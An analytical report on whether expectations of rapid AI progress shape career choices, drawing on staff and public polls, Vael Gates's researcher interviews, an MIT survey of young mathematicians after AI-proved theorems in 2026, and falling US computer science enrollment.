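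*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains how the two polls differed. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments on August 9–12, 2026, so the results include sales and legal staff as well as researchers. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults on August 11–23 through an opt-in online panel. The public could answer "don't know", and 12–21% did, depending on the question. The analysis left those answers out. Staff could skip questions but could not answer "don't know". These differences are much too small to produce a gap of 52 percentage points.

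Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar among staff and the public. They suggest that the two groups share a theory of the labor market but have different experience of AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. But the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, and we might expect them to disagree more about this if daily experience were the main source of the gap. The results could be explained equally well by the company attracting people who already expected fast progress.

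### Do people who expect AGI want to work on safety?

A researcher's interest in working on alignment is closer to a career move than a timeline forecast is. In February and March 2022, months before the launch of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates asked when AI might be general enough to replace people in all current jobs, including scientists and chief executives. Gates then presented the arguments that very intelligent systems might not pursue exactly what their designers intended and might have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers discussed whether these arguments were valid and whether they would work on alignment themselves.

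Researchers who expected AGI sooner were more interested in alignment research, and believing that AGI would happen at all was almost a precondition for concern. But the timelines were long by today's standards. The three researchers who already worked on alignment all expected AGI within 50 years, but their answers on timing had nothing else in common.

Academics were slightly more interested in alignment research than people in industry, even though industry researchers weakly tended to have shorter timelines. Gates suggests that many researchers took the question as a practical one about whether they were free to take on an alignment project close to their existing work. A professor who expects AGI in 2060 can start such a project next term, while an engineer who expects it in 2035 might have to change jobs to do the same.

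Researchers were more likely to accept the arguments if they worked at higher-ranked universities, had more influential publications, or had already heard of AI safety. Gates tested dozens of relationships without correcting for the number of comparisons. If 40 of these relationships did not exist, two would on average still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so the weaker results may not be real.

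Five or six months after the interviews, Gates followed up with 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. About half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or roughly a dozen people, said it had led them to take some new action in their work. During the interview, none of the dozen had expressed interest in working on alignment. Neither researchers' timelines nor their agreement with the arguments predicted who would act. Researchers who had said during the interview that they were changing their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people).

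These results are a reason to be cautious about stated intentions, but they don't show how much effect the conversations had. Gates had no comparison group of researchers who discussed something else, and people may exaggerate an interview's effect when the interviewer asks about it. A yes-or-no question about "new actions" also doesn't distinguish changing fields from taking a smaller step.

Familiarity with safety ideas may matter as much as when researchers expect AGI. The 2025 survey in which safety researchers disagreed most strongly that AGI was too far away to worry about also tested its 111 experts' knowledge of these ideas. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Explaining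 the ideas might make more researchers concerned, but the link may instead exist because worried researchers read more about them. Concern alone doesn't lead most people into safety research, since 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

### Why timelines differ between workplaces

Suppose that 20% of all AI researchers have short timelines, but 80% of those at a certain safety organization do. This could be a selection effect, in which people with short timelines were far more likely to apply, so that 80% of each new group of employees already held that view. Or the organization may have hired people with the same mix of views as everyone else and then changed the minds of three-quarters of those who disagreed (20% + 0.75 × 80% = 80%). A third factor could also have produced the figure without either effect, for example if people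 made friends in AI safety at university and got both a forecast and a job lead from them. A survey of the organization on a single day would find 80% in all three cases, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

If beliefs about timelines lead researchers to choose certain jobs, news that shortens timelines should send more of them into safety or to frontier labs. If jobs change beliefs instead, the same news might move few people. Lab employees would then have short timelines because they work at labs, which they may have joined for the pay or computing power.

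Employers do some of the selecting themselves. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Anthropic was asking job candidates a blunt question about money because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried people were joining for the wrong reasons. Candidates who can convincingly say they came for the mission probably expect powerful AI soon more often than other candidates do, even though the question screens for motives rather than timelines.

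The workplace could also plausibly change what people expect. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents working interactively with Anthropic's employees logged six hours for every hour the employees worked. Employees also hear a lot about the future from their chief executive. Amodei leads the company through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to all staff, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026).

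Most employees have had little time to absorb these influences. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median employee had been at Anthropic for about nine months. This makes it more likely that selection explains the views 91% of staff share, because influence would have had to change nearly every skeptic's mind within months. Influence is still possible, since someone surrounded by AI agents might revise a forecast in weeks.

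Heavy use of AI could also lead people both to expect rapid progress and to get jobs at AI companies, even if neither the forecast nor the job caused the other. In a survey on AI use that Anthropic published in June 2026, over 35% of respondents expected AI to be able to do most of their work within a year. Heavy users may come to expect rapid progress wherever they work, and they may also be the people AI companies most want to hire.

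### What following the same people would add

A survey that asked the same researchers for their timelines before and after some of them changed jobs would help separate these explanations. Suppose 50% of a safety organization's recruits have short timelines when they apply, compared with 20% of other researchers, and a year later the shares are 80% and 30%. The gap was 30 points before anyone started work. It then grew by 20 points, because the share rose by 30 points among recruits but only 10 among the other researchers, who saw the same news about AI.

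The timing of the first survey matters because applicants often read about an employer's field before an interview. Someone who applied for the salary and then adopted a 2032 forecast while preparing would look, in a survey on the first day of work, like someone who applied because of the forecast. Researchers would also have to keep tracking people who quit, because if employees who doubt short timelines leave first, the share who believe in them will rise even if nobody changes their mind.

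Even this design couldn't rule out every factor that influences both forecasts and job choices. The 30-point gap among applicants might come from friends who gave them both the forecast and the idea of applying. Researchers could ask about friends, prior use of AI and job offers in the first survey and compare people who gave similar answers, but this wouldn't account for factors they didn't think to ask about.

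Repeating a poll with new respondents provides much less information than questioning the same people again. Park reports that Morning Consult put Anthropic's questions to 7,613 adults in September 2026 and found that 44% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% in August. Because the two polls didn't question the same people, they can't show who changed their mind or whether those people had begun using AI at work.

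In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its planned three-year panel how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but some individual forecasts changed much more. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by more than a full level.

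The panel could show whether people who change jobs also change their forecasts, but it is small for this purpose. If 5% of those 264 people moved between universities, companies and nonprofits in a year, there would be only about 13 moves, in several directions. At that rate, a study would need 3,000 researchers to observe 150 moves in a year.

Tracking individuals also shows how quickly a forecast can change, even if a career decision based on it doesn't. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* follows named forecasters because an average can change simply when different people are forecasting. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurković all moved their dates later during 2025, the same year Forbes quoted Jurković on what students lose by staying in college. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier in 2026, as did everyone else in the data who revised a forecast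 between January and April. A researcher who left a doctorate in early 2025 because of short timelines might therefore have given a later date by that December, then moved it earlier by spring 2026. A study that recorded the researcher's timelines only after the move could link the decision to a forecast that didn't influence it.

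## What early-career mathematicians say they will do

In 2026, AI solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so mathematicians no longer have to imagine AI doing their job, as people do when they give a date for AGI. A young mathematician can think AGI is far off and still believe that their skills will lose their market value before their career would normally end (expected obsolescence). Early-career mathematicians' answers therefore show how researchers react when AI takes over their own work, which differs somewhat from how they react to short timelines.

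### What AI proved, and when

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. ChatGPT had just solved two other major problems. Howlett (2026) writes in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that a few months earlier, any one of these results could have won a young mathematician a coveted tenure-track job, which can become permanent. On September 8, mathematicians used Anthropic and OpenAI models to solve one of the famous Millennium Prize problems, the first solved in 20 years. OpenAI released hundreds more results on October 6.

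A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with Claude for about six weeks to prove a more general statement that implies the hypothesis, according to 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on AI and young mathematicians. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A month earlier, Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, had guessed that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together around 2050.

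AI could also solve the smaller problems that students work on to learn how to do research. The University of Minnesota Duluth runs a summer program in which each undergraduate works on an open problem and usually publishes a paper. A month before the 2026 program, the organizers gave ChatGPT 20 problems they were considering, and it settled eight. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (Defant, Hodges and Kravitz, 2026) reports that many of the solutions would have made excellent undergraduate papers, or even doctoral ones. The organizers found enough other problems, but these were harder than usual, and students worried more than earlier groups about whether their results were important.

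### The MIT survey

Three doctoral students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. They published the results as *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* on October 29, 2026. Almost all the responses came in before October 6, so they reflect the summer's breakthroughs but not OpenAI's October release or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

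*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives the results for several questions. The main career question was whether the probability of "continuing in academic math after your PhD/postdoc" had risen or fallen over the last couple of months.

| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenured job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
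| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The 70% figure is the share who reported a lower chance of staying, not the share who plan to leave. A student whose chance fell from 95% to 90% and one whose chance fell from 60% to 10% would both be counted in it. If all 268 people answered the question, about 187 reported a fall. An average fall of five percentage points among them would mean about nine fewer people staying, while an average fall of 40 points would mean about 75 fewer.

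A large majority of the young mathematicians surveyed had become less sure of an academic career, but few had settled on a different one. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 81% had considered changing their career or academic plans because of AI, while 8% had already decided to do so and 56% were undecided. It is unclear whether the 8% refers to all respondents or only to those who had considered a change, but either way it is about 20 people.

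### Who was likely to answer

The survey began as a small questionnaire for MIT's mathematics department. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff wanted to write to the department about the difficulties AI was causing. The questionnaire then spread to other universities. Participation was voluntary, and the three researchers say the sample doesn't represent all mathematicians.

People who were upset about AI had more reason to fill in the form and send it to friends. If only 40% of early-career mathematicians had become less likely to stay, they would still make up 70% of the sample by responding at three and a half times the rate of everyone else, which is plausible for a questionnaire that grew out of complaints. But this is unlikely to explain the whole imbalance. If equal numbers had become more and less likely to stay, the reported result would require the less likely group to respond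 at nearly eight times the other group's rate.

Some pessimists were probably missing from the responses too. Someone who had quit a doctorate in August might not have seen a form that spread among graduate students, and a student who had lost interest in the field might not have bothered to fill it in.

The timing also complicates the link to AI. Many people finishing a doctorate or a postdoc prepare job applications in early fall, and some might naturally become gloomier about their prospects then in any year. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff had no answers from an earlier fall for comparison. Still, respondents who said they had considered new plans "because of AI" were reporting more than the usual worries about finding a job.

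### Why they might leave

The most familiar reason is that there may be fewer jobs. One respondent asked why a university would pay a postdoc $40,000 a year when it could give a professor $2,000 worth of AI use instead. The comparison leaves out postdocs' teaching and advising, but an administrator short of money might find it persuasive, and the postdoc would have the least power to object.

Competition for the remaining jobs may already be changing how people work. More than 60% of respondents who used AI in their research paid for a subscription themselves, even though over half of the users disliked it. About 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the top version of ChatGPT. 凤凰网 attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. One pure mathematician said a collaborator had lost months of work when AI companies announced new results that made several papers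 in progress no longer worth publishing.

The second reason, that AI may take away what made the work worth doing, would remain even if universities guaranteed everyone a job. When respondents were asked why they had chosen mathematics, they most often picked understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with solving problems third. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can check every plank and cross safely, but you won't understand why the bridge has to be there if you have never touched the rock in the valley.

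In the model of training under a hazard rate, people who enjoy research enough can ignore the risk to their careers, and mathematicians seem likely to be among them. But the fall in motivation suggests that AI can reduce their enjoyment as well as their expected pay. A student could then have good reason to leave in 2027 even if a permanent job were certain, because research would be less enjoyable.

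Nearly 70% of respondents also feared that funding for basic mathematics was increasingly going to private AI labs. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, a guide for graduate students, Aougab (2026) says the Trump administration had recently announced that it intended to move more money from universities to private AI development. Such cuts could eliminate jobs even if AI proved no more theorems. Someone who left for this reason would be responding to a budget, though politicians' expectations of AI might have shaped it.

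In mid-October the Simons Foundation, a major funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million program with OpenAI and Anthropic. It pays for workshops, checking AI-assisted results and developing professional standards, and gives researchers access to models. A commenter on Tao's blog estimated that the money would cover only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and complained that the program mainly helped the labs process their own output. Even a program ten times larger would do little for someone who wants to find proofs rather than check them.

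The survey can't show how much each reason contributes, because the same person can have all three. One question helps separate the fear of having no job from the loss of interest in the work. Over half of the respondents said they would rather leave the field than only digest and explain proofs found by AI. Promising these people more jobs would not be enough to keep them unless the jobs included some discovery. But answers about an imagined job are weak evidence, and some people who reject the idea now might accept a real offer with a salary in a good city.

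### Will the profession change or disappear?

Many established mathematicians think that AI will change their profession without ending it. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), who work at MIT, argue that people will still have to decide which questions matter, interpret the answers and pass on mathematical culture. They expect universities to keep employing human teachers, partly because institutions change slowly and partly because some mathematics jobs are funded by donations that universities generally can't use for anything else. They admit that nobody can make a meaningful long-term prediction, but think mathematicians are in a better position than people in many other intellectual professions.

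Alex Kontorovich makes a bolder case in a dialogue with Thomas Koberda, *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026). He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI can solve alone any problem it could solve with human help. He then assumes that deep thought makes people's lives richer, that pure mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to think deeply, and that most people prefer to learn from other people. His main evidence for the last assumption is the unpopularity of online lessons during the COVID-19 pandemic. He concludes that some students will want to study advanced mathematics and will need human experts to teach them. The argument does not depend on outside research funding, and Kontorovich is willing to suppose that all of it disappears.

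The argument shows at most that some demand for mathematicians would survive. A student deciding whether to finish a doctorate needs to know how much. If universities cut 1,000 permanent jobs to 200, human mathematics would continue, but four-fifths of the jobs today's students hoped for would be gone. Teaching jobs might also leave no time for research, the part of the career many students trained for.

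Koberda accepts some of Kontorovich's assumptions only reluctantly, and sometimes lies awake wondering whether human mathematicians will have any jobs in a few years. Kontorovich expects universities that keep their mathematics departments to do better than those that close them, and others to eventually learn from the mistake. Koberda replies that if this takes decades, the tradition of training mathematicians could break before anyone notices. He says the University of Chicago considered replacing much of its foreign-language teaching with ChatGPT, although it apparently did not go ahead.

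Younger mathematicians have objected to the idea that explaining AI's proofs could become their main work. Some survey respondents thought the idea appealed mostly to AI companies and to professors with secure jobs. They asked who would fund many young researchers to explain proofs that machines had already found, and said AI would soon be able to explain them too. Etingof and Gerovitch could answer that AI can't fully replace this work because the value of an explanation lies partly in a person understanding it. Even if that is true, it is still unclear who would pay for the work.

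Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a professor at the University of Connecticut, said it would be "paradoxical" not to want to study a field during a scientific revolution. An anonymous doctoral student wrote that this "completely misses the point of why I do mathematics". In Proofs and Prompts' *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”* (2026), Lozano-Robledo urged professors to read the student's post because many students felt the same way and were planning to leave. He had already warned that the field was about to lose a generation, but he still encouraged students to stay and shape how mathematicians use AI.

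Both sides think that the old career, in which people advance by being first to prove theorems, is in trouble. They differ mainly in what they have time to wait for. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career", but a postdoc whose contract ends in 2027 is at a different stage. Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to judge candidates more by talks, discussion and mentoring than by papers, and in November the German Mathematical Society called for better conditions for young researchers. Such changes could save many careers if universities made them quickly, but over half of the survey's respondents thought their own department was not responding adequately to AI.

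### Early-career researchers in other fields

Interviews from the year before give a calmer picture. The Harbingers project has followed the working habits of early-career researchers for a decade. *Do early career researchers consider AI as an opportunity or a threat?* (2026) reports on its 2025 round of interviews, with more than 60 people in six countries and many subjects. The team concluded that AI was a "double-edged sword", with huge potential and serious challenges.

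The interviewers asked over 50 questions, but none directly about job security or employment prospects. Interviewees brought up careers only while answering other questions about AI. This makes the interviews hard to compare with the MIT survey, since people asked directly about leaving will mention worries they might not raise on their own. But a researcher who raises the subject without being asked probably cares about it. The team chose people who were convenient to reach, so the interviews can't show how common any view was.

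The team also used NotebookLM, an AI tool, for the first analysis of the interviews. The interviewers found its report highly plausible and good at describing themes, but weaker at picking out differences between people and unusual cases. That is a drawback for studying careers, because the unusual cases that matter are the few people about to leave a field.

*Are AI-empowered early career researchers proving to be the harbingers of change?* (2026) summarizes the last two rounds and draws on over 150 researchers in eight countries. Those in their twenties made more practical use of AI and seemed to use it strategically to advance their careers. The main obstacle to changing how research works was the traditional practice of judging researchers by metrics such as how much they publish. Young mathematicians complain about being judged in a similar way, but AI now threatens the output used to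 judge them.

The difference in mood could mean that opinion worsened between 2025 and 2026, that mathematicians are more exposed to AI than most researchers, or simply that the two teams asked different people different questions. Asking the Harbingers group the MIT career question would help show which explanation is right.

### From saying to leaving

Even before AI could do research, many people who trained in mathematics did not end up in permanent academic jobs. *Results from a 2016 Pilot Survey on Math Post-docs* (2017) found that 25% of people leaving American postdocs took tenure-track jobs in departments that grant doctorates, and another 9% took tenure-track jobs at colleges without doctoral programs. Many of the rest took another postdoc. In Poland, *Why Do Students (Not) Choose Second-Cycle Mathematics Studies?* (2024) found that fewer than 55% of mathematics students intended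 to continue in the subject. Of 82 who gave reasons for not continuing at their university, 37 saw no point in it for their careers. A high rate of exits in 2027 could therefore show an effect of AI only if it were higher than the usual rate.

The number of working mathematicians could also stay the same while many people leave. If 300 people compete for 100 permanent jobs and AI leads 90 people to give up, the other 210 can still fill every job, so the number of professors would not change. The loss would appear in the number of applicants, and perhaps in their ability if the best candidates had the best alternatives.

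The Ohio State experiment and Gates's interviews with AI researchers give little reason to treat stated plans as forecasts. Mathematicians might follow through more often, since their temporary contracts force them to decide within a few years. They might also want to stay but have to leave because no university hires them.

It is also unclear where they would go. None of the three articles describing the MIT results mentions a question about this, so the survey is not evidence that mathematicians are moving into AI. Etingof and Gerovitch list AI safety among the promising areas of work for mathematicians, and Alpöge's job shows that frontier labs hire them for capabilities work too. But mathematicians who leave universities have long had good prospects in other industries, and people who dislike using AI may not want to build it.

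The survey's anonymity makes it hard to match answers to later jobs. Mark Hagen, a mathematician at the University of Bristol, is collecting longer answers from researchers, who may sign their names, and publishing them with details about each person's position. Hagen (2026), in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, says that this is not meant to be a rigorous survey, but that he understands others are planning one with social scientists. If they invited a random sample, asked each person for a numerical probability of staying, and contacted the same people again in 2028, they could compare the forecasts with who had left. If the forecasts were accurate, about 60 of every 100 people who gave themselves a 60% chance of staying should still be there.

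## Enrollment data and students' choice of field

Most of the young mathematicians who had become less sure of an academic career had not yet left it. Undergraduates can more easily change direction by choosing a different major, and colleges record their choices. American enrollment in computer science, the usual starting point for a career in AI, fell in fall 2025 after years of growth and fell again in fall 2026.

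### How far computer science has fallen

News reports give the drop as 8.1%, 8.4% or 3.6%, but these figures cover different terms and types of college. All three come from the National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects records from colleges with 97% of the country's students.

The 8.1% drop is for undergraduates at four-year institutions in fall 2025. According to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026), their number fell to about 606,000, which implies a loss of roughly 53,000. Graduate enrollment fell by 14.0%, to about 190,000. The 3.6% drop is also from fall 2025, but the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) gives it only for undergraduates at colleges that award mainly associate degrees and some bachelor's degrees. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Computer science enrollment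 is plunging*, quotes the 3.6% without that detail, next to the 8.4% drop at four-year institutions in spring 2026. A reader would think the decline had more than doubled within months, but at four-year institutions it only went from 8.1% to 8.4%.

The table shows changes in computer and information science enrollment from the same term a year earlier. The spring figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) and the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026). The newest figures come from the Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

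| Term | Undergraduates, four-year | Undergraduates, mainly associate degrees | Undergraduates, two-year | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | −8.1% | −3.6% | — | −14.0% |
| Spring 2026 | −8.4% | −9.3% | −11.2% | — |
| Fall 2026 (preliminary) | −12.4% | — | −12.3% | −10.4% |

The fall 2025 and spring 2026 figures cover mostly the same students, so they can't be added together. The fall 2026 drop is in addition to the one in fall 2025, and the two leave four-year undergraduate enrollment about a fifth below its fall 2024 level. The preliminary figures cover a smaller set of institutions, though, and may change in January.

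These are counts of everyone in a program, so part of the drop reflects decisions from years ago. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers university computing departments, found that 12.9% fewer students started a computer science bachelor's degree in 2025. The number who finished one rose 12.8% to a record, because those students had enrolled during the boom. Suppose a department has three classes of 100 students and a graduating class of 115. If 87 new students replace the 115, total enrollment falls 6.7%, even though nobody has switched majors. The fall in new students is therefore a better measure of how choices have changed. It also means total enrollment will probably keep falling for some years even if interest stabilizes now.

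Among bachelor's students who started in fall 2024, 85.0% of those in computer science returned to college for a second fall. This was the lowest rate among the ten largest fields and 1.3 percentage points lower than for computer science students who started in 2022. In engineering, 93.1% returned.

### Out of computing, or around within it?

Many students have moved to fields that also need mathematics. *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster* (Rumage, 2026) reports that engineering grew by 7.3% in 2025–26, more than any other field, with gains of 13.8% in electrical engineering and 11.4% in mechanical engineering. Department heads told the Computing Research Association that students thought engineering was less susceptible to AI. Building data centers has also created jobs for electrical and mechanical engineers, so the AI boom may be attracting students to engineering as well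 as driving them out of programming.

Others have stayed in computing but chosen a newer specialty. Enrollment in computer science itself fell by 11.2% in 2025–26, compared with 8.1% across all computing majors. In a Computing Research Association survey of 130 universities, 62% reported a fall in computer science enrollment, but AI programs grew at 56% of institutions and cybersecurity programs at 58%. MIT's major in AI and decision-making, which started in 2022, is now its second most popular, after computer science.

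The most suggestive data come from the University of California, where computer science enrollment fell by 6% in 2025. Enrollment rose only at San Diego, the only campus with a dedicated AI major. About 20% of applications to San Diego's computer science department were for that major. San Diego differs from the other campuses in many ways, so this doesn't show that the AI major caused the growth, but the pattern is what we would expect if some students wanted to work on AI and worried that an ordinary computer science degree would prepare them for the wrong job.

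Movement within computing can explain only part of the national decline. Federal statistics classify AI degrees under computer and information sciences, so a student who switches from computer science to AI normally stays in the total. Data science is counted separately and is growing fast, but it had just under 80,000 students in fall 2025. That year, computer science lost about 53,000 undergraduates at four-year institutions and 31,000 graduate students, more than the total number of data science students.

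Students in other majors are also learning about AI. *The computer science major is dying* (Hollingsworth, 2026) reports that Northwestern University doubled its computer science staff during the boom and now has fewer incoming majors, but is trying to hire three more professors because so many other students want courses. Counts of computing majors leave out these students, such as a psychology major with a minor in AI. Few of them will go on to train frontier models, but most of the 606,000 undergraduates in computing won't either. Researchers at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic often have doctorates, so a change in the number of computer science majors is evidence about the pool from which future AI researchers come, not about how many there will be.

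### Are students avoiding the fields AI can do?

If students are responding to AI, enrollment should fall most in fields that teach what AI does well. Light (2026), in *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, tested this with enrollment records for 50 million course sections offered since 1996 at 1,019 American colleges. Light extracted the tasks in each course description, such as "analyze data" or "write essays", and scored each field by how much language models can speed up those tasks. Statistics and computer science scored near the top, followed by English and the social sciences.

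Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, enrollment trends were similar in fields more and less exposed to AI. By 2025–26, enrollment in a field had fallen about 1.5% relative to a field one standard deviation less exposed. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between sociology and computer science. Part of this small effect comes from English, which had already been losing students for years. Computer science's share of enrollment fell in 2025–26 for the first time in about two decades.

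Light's 1.5% effect is much smaller than the Clearinghouse's 8.1%, but the two figures measure different things. The 1.5% is an average across all exposed fields, some of which grew. Light also counts course seats, so a music student taking an introduction to machine learning partly offsets the loss of a computer science major. Students may be turning away from computer science degrees faster than from computer science courses.

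In June 2026 Goldman Sachs published a comparison of more than 180 majors that found a clearer shift. For each major, the bank's economists averaged the risk of automation by AI across the jobs recent graduates held. Lichtenberg (2026), in *College students are voting with their feet on AI*, reports that enrollment in computer science and in computer programming each fell by more than 10% in 2025–26, while health care and engineering grew by about 3% on average. The economists found no link between risk and enrollment before 2024–25. The bank wrote the analysis for investors who want to know how quickly workers will adjust, and the result depends on which majors it counts as risky.

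Goldman treats engineering as fairly safe, so a student who moves there from computer science counts as moving away from AI. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* uses a measure that rates engineering as highly exposed, so by that measure the same student has moved from one exposed field to another. It found that enrollment in the most exposed degrees was 8% higher than in 2017, despite the fall in computer science. That comparison includes five years before ChatGPT, so it could hide a recent reversal. The Economic Innovation Group also points out that knowing AI can do some of a job's tasks doesn't tell you whether employers will hire fewer people to do it. The same limitation applies to Goldman's index and Light's scores.

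In an interview for Education Next's *Higher Ed Has Withstood Past Innovative Shocks. AI Is Hitting Different*, Light said students leaving computer science at selective research universities were mostly choosing business and economics. Economics is also highly exposed to AI, since its students learn to analyze data and write about it. Light thinks the move makes more sense as a response to perceived risk in the job market than to the tasks AI can perform.

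### What students say they have done

Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, an education charity, polled 3,801 college students in October 2025, and 16% said they had already changed their major because of AI's possible effects. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* reports that the figure was 25% among students in technology, 26% in vocational fields, 21% among men and 12% among women. Although the results were published in 2026, they fit the fall 2025 enrollment figures better than the latest ones.

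The poll results don't show which way students moved. Someone who left computer science for nursing and someone who left history for data science could both say they changed majors because of AI. If the pollsters grouped students by their major at the time of the survey, those who left technology for nursing count under health care, and the 25% for technology consists of students who moved into technology or between technology majors. That figure is especially easy to misread as the share of technology students who left.

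The figure also seems high compared with enrollment records. The country had 16.2 million undergraduates in fall 2025, and 16% of them would be about 2.6 million people, nearly 50 times the year's loss of computing majors at four-year institutions. Most of those changes must have canceled out, involved fields other than computing, or happened in earlier years. Some students may also have changed for several reasons and cited AI because it was in the question.

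### Forecasts or the job market?

The drop in enrollment came after the job market for young programmers had weakened, so freshmen choosing a major in fall 2025 could see that older students were struggling without relying on a forecast. Using records from the payroll company ADP, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that by July 2025 employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Their August 2026 paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young ...*, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Rumage cites 2023 data showing that new computer science graduates were already more likely to be unemployed than history or communications graduates.

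This order of events fits the cobweb model, in which students respond to the current job market. Pierfrancesco Mei, the Goldman economist, notes that students have usually taken a few years to respond to changes in demand, but thinks they may be moving faster this time because AI is so prominent in the news. The dates don't clearly support that, since employment of young developers began falling in late 2022 and computer science enrollment began falling in 2025, about the usual delay.

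In the 2023 survey, AI researchers already expected AGI much sooner than they had before, but students kept enrolling in computer science. Perhaps few 18-year-olds read such surveys, in which case the forecasts can't have influenced most of them directly.

If students believed in short timelines, enrollment should also have fallen more in long programs than in short ones. In fall 2026, computing enrollment fell by 12.4% at four-year institutions and 12.3% at two-year ones, and in the spring it had fallen more at two-year colleges. The comparison is imperfect because many students at two-year colleges plan to transfer and finish a bachelor's degree, but there is no sign that enrollment fell less in short programs.

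Total undergraduate enrollment rose by 0.6% in fall 2026. Enrollment in health majors at four-year institutions grew by 6.2%, and might have grown more if nursing schools had more room. This growth suggests that students are worried about programming jobs in particular, not that they expect AGI.

Computer science has also lost students before for reasons other than AI. After the dot-com crash of 2000, when many internet companies failed and programmers lost their jobs, the number of new computer science majors at American research universities fell by about half within six years. Light finds that the recent dip in the field's share of enrollment is much smaller. Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science* mentions another dip in the late 1980s and says enrollment rebounded after both. A bad job market could therefore explain a fall of the present size on its own.

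It is harder to say how much of the bad job market is due to AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI. Light is cautious about this, and The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* describes his finding as a warning sign, not proof that AI caused the fall. Light's paper also points out that AI makes computing courses easier, which should attract students, and makes the skills seem less valuable, which should put them off, but the data measure only the net effect.

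Students could also be reacting to both the job market and a forecast. A sophomore who sees few openings in 2025 has to guess whether 2028 will be better. After the dot-com crash, students who bet on a recovery graduated into a growing industry. A student who expects AI to keep improving has less reason to make that bet. Forecasts may therefore matter most for whether enrollment recovers when hiring does, which nobody can observe yet.

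### Visas and research money

Graduate enrollment needs a separate explanation because many graduate students come from abroad. According to The PIE News, which covers international education, international students make up 77% of computer science master's graduates in the United States. Their applications depend on visas and the right to work after graduation, both of which became less certain in 2025.

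*First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), from NCSES, the federal center for science statistics, covers science, engineering and health. It shows that the number of full-time master's students on temporary visas fell from 150,855 in 2024 to 112,205 in 2025, while the number of citizens and permanent residents rose from 171,182 to 184,096. If AI had simply made graduate study less attractive, we would expect the number of citizens and permanent residents to fall too.

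A rough calculation suggests that visas alone could account for the fall in new computer science master's students. Across all these fields, the number of new full-time master's students on visas fell by 32.5%, while the number of new domestic students rose by about 7%. If 77 of every 100 new computer science students came from abroad and both groups followed those trends, the total would drop by about 23%. The actual drop at the departments in the Taulbee survey was 10.3%. The calculation is crude because the 77% describes graduates rather than new students, and computer science departments may have kept more of their foreign students than other departments did. Still, it leaves no part of the drop that beliefs about AI are needed to explain.

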